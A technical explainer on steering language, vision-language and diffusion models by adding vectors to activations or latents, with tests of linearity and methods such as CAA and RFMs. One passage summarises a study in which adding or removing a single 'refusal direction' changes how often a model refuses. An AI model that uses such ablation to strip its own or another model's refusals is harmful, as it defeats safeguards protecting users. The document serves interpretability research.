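# Steering concepts with straight directions: language and vision-language model activations compared with diffusion latents

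## Hidden activations, generative latents and the meanings of "linear"

Concept steering changes what a neural network produces by adding a vector to the numbers inside it while it runs. The network's weights stay as training left them. Someone who wants a chatbot to write more cheerfully, or an image generator to draw older faces, looks for a vector that corresponds to cheerfulness or to age and adds some multiple of it at a chosen point in the computation:

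x' = x + αv

Here x is the internal state at that point, v is the steering vector, α sets the steering strength, and x' is the state from which the computation continues. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain v. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) reviews a range of activation-steering methods for image generators and finds that they share this update.

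The rule assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that v has the same meaning at every x. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which a model encodes some concepts approximately as directions in its representation space, from a strong form, in which it encodes all or the vast majority of concepts that way. Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for current language models and finds abundant evidence for the weak form. But the weak form is very hard to refute. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a defender can always reply that a concept found to have no direction was never among the "some". The weak form therefore doesn't guarantee that the particular concept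 a person wants to steer has a direction, so that concept has to be tested separately.

The idea predates the models it is now applied to. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, could capture analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The arithmetic worked less consistently than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. Image researchers soon found similar directions in generative adversarial networks, which turn a random vector into a picture in a single pass. Moving that vector in one direction could add a smile to a face. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which treats features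 as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the vectors of other tokens (the mechanism for this is attention), and adds the update to what was there before. If H is the set of token vectors entering a layer and B is what the layer computes, the next layer receives

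H + B(H).

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map and a normalising function turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A hidden activation is any intermediate vector that the network computes. The residual stream is the most popular place to steer because each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector added after layer 15 stays in the sum and reaches every later layer unless some layer cancels it. Attention also carries the vector's influence to later tokens.

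A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, usually by converting each image into additional tokens. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors to the width of the language model's token vectors. The resulting image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and each has its own position in the residual stream from the first layer onward. A steering vector can therefore be added at the image positions, the text positions or both. Some designs instead keep the image vectors outside the sequence, and the language layers attend to them there.

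### From noise to an image

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. Its training examples come from a forward process that does the opposite and mixes a clean image x_0 with Gaussian noise ε. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

x_t = α_t x_0 + β_t ε

At t = 0, the signal coefficient α_t is 1 and the noise coefficient β_t is 0. At the last step, T, α_t is close to 0 and β_t is close to 1. This α_t is unrelated to the steering strength α. The noise level is how much noise remains at a given step, and β_t/α_t is one measure of it.

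The denoiser is a network that receives x_t and t and predicts the noise in it, ε_θ(x_t, t). Rearranging the mixture gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − β_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α_t

To generate a picture, a sampler starts from pure noise x_T and repeatedly moves to a slightly lower noise level. The early samplers injected fresh randomness at each step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a deterministic alternative, DDIM. Writing s for the next, less noisy step, its update is

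x_s = α_s x̂_0 + β_s ε_θ(x_t, t).

The sampler adds a smaller amount of the same predicted noise back to the estimated clean image. Since it adds no new randomness after the start, x_T alone determines the final image. Song and colleagues found that 20-step and 1,000-step runs from the same x_T often produced very similar images that differed only in detail.

A deterministic sampler can also run backwards, from an image to noise that approximately regenerates it. This is DDIM inversion, and it matters because without it only images that the model itself has made come with a known x_T. Solving the update above for x_t gives

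x_t = (α_t/α_s)(x_s − β_s ε_θ(x_t, t)) + β_t ε_θ(x_t, t).

The equation has x_t on both sides because the noise prediction requires the state that the step is meant to find. Standard inversion therefore uses the prediction at x_s instead, as *DIA* (2025) explains. This introduces little error when the steps are small. When Song and colleagues encoded the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set to noise and decoded them again, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000 (on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). Yet *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) maintains that no existing method accurately infers the latents from the image. Both claims can be true, because a low reconstruction error shows that the recovered noise reproduces the image, but not whether it is the noise that originally generated it.

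Many image generators do all this on a compressed code instead of on pixels. In Stable Diffusion, an encoder maps the image to a smaller array, diffusion takes place there, and a decoder turns the finished array back into a picture (*Diffusion Models*, 2025). A 512 × 512 picture with three colour channels becomes a 4 × 64 × 64 array, which has one forty-eighth as many numbers (*Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, 2023).

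The denoiser comes in two main designs. The first, the U-Net, shrinks the height and width of its input through a series of blocks, processes the result at the lowest resolution, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so some of it bypasses the bottleneck. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) named the bottleneck activations h-space. The bottleneck is small in height and width but has many channels. In Stable Diffusion it has 1,280 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 81,920 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the array that the sampler updates.

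A diffusion transformer has no such bottleneck. It cuts the noisy array into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, with a residual stream at each patch. FLUX.1, the model that Butt and colleagues steer, has 57 blocks. For a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image, its residual stream has 4,096 patches, with a vector of 3,072 numbers for each. In both designs, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, called the text embedding, which condition the denoiser at every step.

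### Where a vector can go in

The steering rule applies at any of these points:

- the residual stream of a language model or a vision-language model, after a chosen layer and at some or all token positions;
- the image tokens of a vision-language model, before they enter the language model or at their positions inside it;
- the text embedding that conditions an image generator;
- the denoiser activations of a diffusion model, at a chosen block and over a chosen range of noise levels, including the residual stream of a diffusion transformer;
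- the starting noise x_T, or a partly denoised x_t further along.

The literature calls several of these "latent". *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) finds that, within diffusion models alone, the word is used for various components, including the noise, the text encoding and the compressed image code. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) edit images by moving x_t, and the latent space in their title is the space of x_t. The "semantic latent space" in the title of Kwon, Jeong and Uh's paper is h-space, a set of denoiser activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) even uses "latent space" for the layers of a language model, which involve no sampler.

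Here, "generative latent" means only the noise or partly denoised code that the sampler carries from step to step. Before the network computes anything, a random number generator draws the initial latent, x_T, from a distribution the designers chose. The denoiser's trained layers compute its activations afresh at each step from the current latent x_t, the noise level and any prompt. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) makes explicit that, in h-space, x_t directly determines the bottleneck activation.

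An edit to x_t changes the state that the sampler carries forward, whereas an edit to an activation changes one noise prediction. The activation edit affects the next step only through the x_s computed from that prediction, and it usually has to be repeated over a range of steps. Evidence about one space also does not transfer to the other. Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space is linear, and they could be right even if straight lines through the starting noise worked poorly.

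### Decodable, steerable, traversable

When an author calls a concept "linear", the claim may be any of three, and they need different evidence.

A concept is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it from the state x. The probe is a classifier that scores the state using a weighted sum of its entries, w·x + b. Suppose a language model processes restaurant reviews, and we take its state at one layer. If some fixed w gives high scores for favourable reviews and low scores for hostile ones, the reviewer's opinion is linearly decodable at that layer.

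A concept is linearly steerable if adding one fixed vector reliably changes that concept in the output. For example, formality would be linearly steerable if the same vector made a letter more formal whether it disputed a gas bill or invited a cousin to a wedding.

A concept is linearly traversable if moving along one fixed vector passes through its true intermediate states in order. For example, if a portrait should age from child to pensioner, increasing α should produce a teenager, then a young adult, then someone in middle age. If the portrait shows a child for most of the range and then abruptly an old person, the traversal has failed, even though both ends are correct. Butt and colleagues show similar behavior in image generators under linear steering, where the starting attribute holds and then jumps to the target.

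A probe's weights may not steer the concept they read, just as pushing up a thermometer's needle does not warm the room. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and steering vectors are also different mathematical objects, although both are lists of the same length. If we re-describe every state x as Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, a steering vector v becomes Av, but the probe weights w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to keep the score the same.

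In experiments, a direction that classifies activations well can still steer poorly. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares several directions, scaled to the same length, for suppressing tool use on mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 70B. A linear probe perfectly separated the states at "code" headings from those at "reasoning" headings on held-out data, yet steering with its weights left average tool use at 1.235. Steering with the difference between the two class means brought it down to 0.235, so the concept was steerable, but the probe's direction was the wrong one to use. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) finds that a linear probe can distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning in a controlled arithmetic task, but steering along the recovered directions brings no consistent improvement. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream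 Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, finds essentially no correlation between the probe's confidence on an individual case and the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the converse failure, in which vectors make a model carry out a task but the usual method of reading activations, through the model's output matrix, does not reveal the answer. In five of ten such cases a small nonlinear probe found the answer, so whether a vector is decodable depends partly on the decoder.

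Traversability is a stronger requirement still, and the days of the week show why decodability does not guarantee it. Some language models arrange the seven days in a circle, as measurements covered later with other curved concepts show. In an idealised version, the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and each day has a probe whose weights point from the centre towards it. Each probe gives its own day a score of 1, the two neighbouring days 0.62 and the rest less, so every day is linearly decodable without error.

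No single vector can mean "one day later", whatever the exact shape of the loop. Seven steps of one day must return the state to its starting point, and seven copies of the same vector add up to zero only if the vector is zero. On the circle, the displacement from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78), while the displacement from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points nearly the other way. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday displacement to Thursday puts the state well outside the circle, 1.76 from the centre, where the probes still classify it as Thursday. Moving along the straight line from Monday to Thursday also fails, because the midpoint lies close to the centre, where no day scores above 0.21.

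Researchers disagree about whether such a circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis. It does if the hypothesis says that each concept has a single direction. Yao and colleagues reply that linearity need not mean one dimension, since the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles, like the one the months form, can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. Even if either defence saves the hypothesis, it does not provide a fixed v that turns Thursday into Friday.

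How much this matters depends on the concept. The day of the week has only seven values, and Butt and colleagues observe that an imperfect path can still end close to the right one. Age is continuous, so every point on the path from a child's face to an old person's should itself be a plausible face.

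## Testing whether a concept is linear before steering it

The tests below run from cheap to expensive. The first four need only recorded states, and the fifth changes the model's output. All but the off-line test start from paired examples, in which one member shows the concept and the other lacks it. For instance, the same question might be followed once by a cautious answer and once by a reckless one. Write x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ for the two states that the network computes at the chosen layer. Then

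Δ_i = x_i⁺ − x_i⁻ and v = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)/n.

The mean difference v is the simplest steering vector, and the next section covers other ways to extract one.

### Probe accuracy

Fit a linear probe on some of the examples and count how often it labels the rest correctly:

accuracy = (held-out states with the right sign of w·x + b) / (all held-out states).

The baseline for a probe's accuracy is the frequency of the more common label. If 80% of a set of photographs show people without glasses, a classifier that always answers "no glasses" scores 80%, so a probe that scores 82% has learned very little. With paired examples, the baseline is 50%. The same test applies to noise recovered by DDIM inversion, which the section on diffusion noise covers.

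Testing the classifier on held-out activations is essential. Braun fitted two kinds of linear classifier to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured how well they separated those same activations. Both separated the classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that hardly respond to steering. But this result was close to guaranteed, because a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled.

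Passing the test on held-out data shows that the concept is linearly decodable at that layer. The model may not use the information, however, and w may not steer it, as in the tool-use experiment, where the probe was perfect but steering with it was ineffective. Failing the test is evidence against linear decodability only at that layer and for that set of examples.

### Agreement and separation

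If one vector is to move every example from "absent" to "present", the individual differences should point roughly the same way. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference:

agreement = average over i of (Δ_i · v) / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖v‖).

An agreement of 1 means all the differences are parallel. Unrelated differences score above 0 because each Δ_i is part of v. If n differences of equal length are mutually perpendicular, the agreement is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. A score of 0.3 from 10 pairs is therefore no evidence of a shared direction.

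Next, project every state onto the steering direction, p = x·v/‖v‖, and compare the two sets of projections. The discriminability index d′ divides the gap between their means by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½(var(p⁺) + var(p⁻))).

If both sets are bell-shaped and equally wide, a random positive state projects further along v than a random negative one 76% of the time when d′ is 1, 92% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 3.

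A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the classes, while d′ measures their separation along the direction that will be added. These directions can differ a lot. For example, two long, thin clusters might lie side by side, with one shifted well forward of the other. A probe separates them easily across the narrow gap, but the difference between their means runs mostly along their length, where they overlap.

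If a concept passes both measures, adding v moves a typical negative state into the region where positive states lie, at least along v. Passing doesn't show whether later layers respond to the move or what the states in between mean.

### Distance from the straight line

For an ordered concept such as age, the intermediate states have to be measured too. Let a be the average state at the start of the range, b the average at the end, and m the average at some point between. The displacement from a to m splits into a part along the line between the endpoints and a part off it:

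u = (b − a)/‖b − a‖
d = m − a
d_on = (d · u)u
d_off = d − d_on

The off-line ratio is ‖d_off‖/‖d‖, which is the sine of the angle between d and the line. It is 0 if m lies on the line and 1 if d is perpendicular to the line.

Suppose three ordered states lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it orders them perfectly. Yet the displacement to the middle state is (1, 1), at 45° to the line between the endpoints. Its on-line part is (1, 0) and its off-line part is (0, 1), which gives

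‖d_off‖/‖d‖ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

Steering halfway along the endpoint line leads to (1, 0), one unit away from the true middle state. The concept can be decoded linearly in the right order, even though the straight line between its endpoints misses the middle state.

The figure of 0.71 is a ratio of lengths and is easy to misread as a share. Shares should be computed from squared lengths, because only those add up to the whole. The squared length of d is 1² + 1² = 2, and the off-line part contributes 1 of it, or half. The length ratios of the two parts are both 0.71, so they add up to more than 1. A claim that "71% of the displacement is off the line" could therefore mean an angle of 45° if it refers to lengths, or 57° if it refers to squared lengths.

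Sampling error can also make a straight concept look curved. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error in m is almost perpendicular to any given line, so nearly all of it counts as off-line. If the error is as long as the true displacement, a perfectly straight concept also scores 0.71. One safeguard is to compute m separately from two halves of the data and check whether the off-line parts point the same way, which they should do only if the bend is real. Measurements of the ratio in FLUX.1 appear later, with other concepts that follow a curved path.

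### Intervening on the state

Only an intervention can establish that a concept is linearly steerable. On multiple-choice questions the usual measure is the difference between two logits, the scores that the model assigns to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept and y⁻ the one that does not,

LD(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)
effect(x) = LD with αv added − LD without it.

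A few large gains can hide many small losses in the average effect over unseen questions, so Braun also counts the "anti-steerable" questions, where the effect is negative. A third measure is the slope of the average LD against the steering strength α, found by repeating the test at several values of α, for example from −1.5 to 1.5.

Two controls help interpret the result. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the change any disturbance of that size would cause, and asking about unrelated concepts shows whether the direction is entangled with them. Even with both controls, a pass applies only to the prompts and strengths tested. Testing traversability also requires checking the outputs at intermediate strengths.

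### How well the measurements predict steering

Braun compared agreement and separation with the results of intervention for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 32-layer model from 2023. Each behaviour had its own set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, on topics such as the assistant's personality, its politics and its willingness to do dangerous things. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offered the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars counted as the behaviour. Braun made two copies of each question, added the answer that showed the behaviour to one and the other answer to the second, and recorded the residual stream after layer 13 at the answer token. The average difference between the two recordings over 250 questions became the steering vector, which Braun tested with α = 1 on 500 other questions.

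Steering moved answers in the intended direction on average, but it moved them the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the behaviours. The six most steerable behaviours had mean effects between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, and answers moved the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of their questions. For the six least steerable, the share was around half.

Agreement and d′ both predicted these differences. Each had a statistically significant rank correlation with the three measures of success, which were the slope, the mean effect and the proportion of questions that moved the wrong way. A typical Δ_i was about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If all the Δ_i have the same length, agreement equals ‖v‖/‖Δ_i‖,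 so these ratios correspond to agreement of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, the difference for a typical pair pointed about 60° away from the steering vector.

Differences in vector length may explain part of the link with effect size. Braun added each v at its natural length, so the behaviours with poor agreement also received a smaller push. The proportion of wrong-way questions followed the same pattern, and it is less affected by length because it depends only on the sign of each effect.

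Braun also asked how many pairs a stable vector needs. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. These figures somewhat overstate the stability because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. The more steerable behaviours needed fewer pairs.

To test whether better examples would make steering more reliable, Braun built the vectors from seven prompt types. A prompt could include an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. The directions of the resulting vectors varied widely, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet all seven types had a positive average effect, none clearly beat the others, and each moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. A behaviour that steered well with one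 prompt type usually steered well with the rest. The effect on individual questions was much less consistent across prompt types, and for some pairs of types the correlation was negative.

Some prompt types can also help a concept pass the agreement test without improving steering. Instructions and worked examples made the differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. The agreement is probably closer because every positive example then contains the same added text, so every difference includes the effect of that text. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only between concepts measured with the same kind of prompt.

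Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, leaves open the possibility that a direction exists but the chosen examples fail to bring it out. Comparing the seven prompt types cannot distinguish between these explanations because they all reuse the same questions. If a concept fails these tests, it is worth trying a different set of examples before giving up on it.

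A later study put numbers on the correlations and extended them to newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personality, five truthfulness and seven safety. Besides agreement, they measured a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻),

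where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative states. The trace, tr, adds up the variance over all dimensions, so SNR counts spread in every direction, while d′ counts only the spread along v. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference against α.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | With dataset differences removed | With layer differences removed |
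|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few dimensions are needed to keep the two classes separable, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the differences vary. Neither improved on the simpler statistics. With all models pooled, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for 58% of the variance. SNR can therefore be used to rank candidate concepts, but a concept with a high SNR can still steer poorly.

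Bhattarai and Alhanai then asked what SNR detects, using artificial data in which they knew the right answer. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The artificial states imitate this:

x = c v_0 + β_1 v_1 + … + β_m v_m.

Here v_0 is the direction of the target concept, and c has different distributions for positive and negative examples. The other v_j are distracting features, only k of which are active in any one state. SNR might rise because v comes closer to v_0, because fewer distractors are active, or because the feature directions overlap less. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and v_0, −0.33 with k, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. Agreement had almost the same correlations.

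A high SNR therefore suggests that averaging has found the concept's direction despite the other features. But the formula gives every artificial concept a true direction, so the experiment can show when v is a good estimate of that direction but cannot show that a real concept has one. The evidence from real models, in this study and in Braun's, is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions and mean-difference vectors.

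### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

Agreement is a cosine, and researchers also use cosines to compare the directions of different concepts. They often treat a value near 0 as a sign that the concepts are independent. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain why that may be wrong and propose a replacement. They start from the last step of a language model, which gives each possible next token y a probability

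Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Here λ(x) is the final state after the context x, and γ(y) is the output vector, or unembedding, of token y.

The change of coordinates that separates probe weights from steering vectors applies here too. Multiplying every output vector γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles between output vectors. For example, if two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) among the output vectors, their cosine is 0.71. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The concepts would therefore look related in one model and unrelated in the other, even though both models produce identical text.

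To fix the angles, Park and colleagues first define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For the concept male→female, one pair is "king" and "queen". If γ(queen) − γ(king) and the differences for all other such pairs are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is the concept's unembedding representation, γ̄. It works as a probe, since

log(Pr(queen | x)/Pr(king | x)) = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

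The concept also has an embedding representation, λ̄, which works as a steering vector. Adding it to λ(x) makes the concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of all causally separable concepts unchanged.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male→female and English→French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English→French and English→German are not, because changing both would require a word to be French and German at once. Separability depends on what the concepts mean, so a researcher can judge it without looking at vectors.

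A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product that gives 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts. The concrete version that Park and colleagues propose is

⟨γ̄_1, γ̄_2⟩_C = γ̄_1ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_2,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. It gives less weight to directions in which the output vectors vary a lot anyway. The value does not change when Aγ replaces γ, because A cancels, so the two models in the example above would now agree. The same matrix converts a probe into a steering vector: λ̄ is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) identifies this framework as the theoretical basis for hoping that steering can be free of side effects, since a push along one concept's direction would not interfere with a concept at right angles to it.

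Lee and colleagues recount experiments with LLaMA-2 in which the directions for gender, English-to-French translation and country-to-capital mapping were orthogonal to those of causally separable concepts. Some later work, such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), uses the test in reverse, treating a causal inner product near 0 as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

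That inference is weak. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of 0, and dividing by the covariance can make vectors more nearly orthogonal. Even meaningless directions should therefore give a value near 0. A value far from 0 is better evidence, and it suggests that the concepts are entangled.

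The definitions also cover fewer concepts than people want to steer. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the definitions require pairs of single tokens. The falsehood of "The earth is flat" is not in any single token, so truthfulness has no such pairs. A pair can also differ in several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Finally, λ is the state after the last layer, whereas Braun, for example, steers at layer 13 of 32.

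### One hypothesis or a family

Yao and colleagues (September 2026) generalise the problem with angles. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, each depending on which representations count as the same. "Linear" may refer to the displacements, probe weights and subspaces already discussed, or to one term in a sum of features. A claim is incomplete until its author specifies the kind of object, the procedure that finds it, the property claimed for it, and the changes of coordinates that leave the representation the same. Those changes form a group, meaning they can be combined and undone.

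Their paper uses three such groups, each contained in the one before. Applied to the tests in this section, they give the following results.

| Changes that count as mere re-description | What they preserve | Test results that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines and subspaces | The best accuracy a linear probe can reach; whether intermediate states lie exactly on the line |
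| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling | Angles as well | Agreement, d′, SNR and the size of the off-line ratio |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts only | Lengths as well | The length of a steering vector |

The three states in the earlier example show the difference between the first two rows. Stretching the vertical axis tenfold moves the middle state to (1, 10) and raises the off-line ratio from 0.71 to 0.995. Shrinking the axis tenfold instead lowers the ratio to 0.10. No invertible linear map can bring the ratio to 0, so the bend remains under any such map, but its size depends on the coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under specific conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that produce the same distribution of outputs or in none of them.

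Researchers cannot always choose the group of transformations freely, because the network's design already allows some that leave its behaviour unchanged. In an attention layer, each token's state yields a query vector and a key vector, and the attention scores depend only on the dot products between queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose preserves these dot products but can change the cosine between two keys. That cosine therefore depends on which of several equivalent parameterizations the model uses. This particular change does not affect the residual stream, so angles measured there do not have this problem.

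Yao and colleagues also find studies that switch from one kind of claim to another partway through. Their main example is Arditi and colleagues' study of how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one mean difference and used it in two ways. They added it to the activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues presented them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either one supports. This makes little difference to someone who only wants to change how often a model refuses.

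Yao and colleagues agree that the angles inside a trained network are facts about that network, whatever other descriptions are possible, because training produces one particular set of weights. But they argue that such a fact should be treated as specific to that network until someone shows that it holds across random seeds and training runs. An agreement of 0.5 in Llama 2 therefore can't serve as a threshold for another model. Anyone who wants a threshold has to calibrate it by steering several concepts in the model they are using.

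## Steering language models through their hidden states

### From prompts to a vector

Steering a language model requires prompts that differ in the concept, a layer and token at which to record activations, a formula that turns the recordings into a vector, and a rule for adding that vector while the model writes. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extract a vector for the fear of marriage this way. They start with 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each one. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to answer as someone who is afraid of marriage. As the model processes each prompt, the program records the residual stream after each layer at a token near the end.

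A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a late token can reflect the whole prompt. Chat models wrap the user's text in a template whose last few tokens mark the start of the assistant's reply. These tokens are identical in all 400 prompts, so any difference in their states across prompts must come from the text before them.

The recordings yield one vector v for each layer. During generation, the program adds αv to the state of every token at each steered layer, and a negative α suppresses the concept. Each new token also depends on the text generated so far, so steering early in the output can influence later sentences through the text as well as through the activations.

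Activation Addition subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA; Rimsky et al., 2024) averages the differences over many pairs, using activations from one layer at the last token, and adds the resulting vector at every token during generation. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) follows CAA to make models answer in German. Each pair consists of a German question and answer and their English counterparts, and Akar records activations at the second-to-last token of the answer. Akar first tried Turkish but switched after noticing how limited the models' knowledge of it was, since a steering vector can strengthen only what a model has already learned.

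Pairing helps because the two members of a pair share a topic, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the marriage example, the two halves contain different statements, so their topics cancel only on average.

### Four ways to compute the vector

CAA uses the mean difference v from the previous section. This assumes that the concept is the only systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. Adding more prompts shrinks the effect of random differences on v, but it does not remove the effect of a systematic one, such as a longer instruction in every prompt that shows the concept.

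A probe's weights also take account of how much the states vary within each class. If both classes are bell-shaped and have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹v.

Suppose the class means differ by (4, 1), and the states in each class have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Then the probe's direction w is proportional to (0.25, 4). The mean difference points mostly along the first axis, while w points almost entirely along the second, where the classes overlap less. Adding the mean difference moves a state by one standard deviation on the first axis and two on the second. Adding a vector of the same length in the probe's direction moves it by about eight standard deviations on the second axis, far outside the range the model normally produces. A shorter vector in that direction would keep the state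 in range but leave out nearly all of the change on the first axis. This may be why the perfect probe in the tool-use experiment steered so badly.

Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, uses probes to choose where to steer. An attention layer divides its work among parallel units called heads. As Akar describes the method, it trains one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones and keeps the K heads whose probes predict best. It then shifts the activations of each selected head along the difference between its mean activations for true and false answers. The method assumes that the heads from which truth is easiest to read are also the ones that influence what the model writes.

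Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues described in 2024, allow the relation between state and concept to be nonlinear. An RFM begins with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new state from the labels of similar training states. Call this predictor f. Its gradient at a state x_i, written ∇f(x_i), points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. The algorithm collects the gradients in a matrix,

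G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ,

known as the average gradient outer product. It then uses G to redefine similarity, so that distance counts for more along directions that affect the prediction, and fits f again. After several rounds it takes the G that belongs to the best predictor. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of that matrix, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall.

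If f were linear, every gradient would equal the same weight vector w, and the top eigenvector would be w scaled to unit length. An RFM can therefore improve on a linear probe only where the relation between activations and concept is nonlinear. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes the projections correlate positively with the labels. This correlation is also worth checking because gradients that point in opposite directions add up in G instead of cancelling, so the top eigenvector can be a direction along which the concept rises for some inputs and falls for others.

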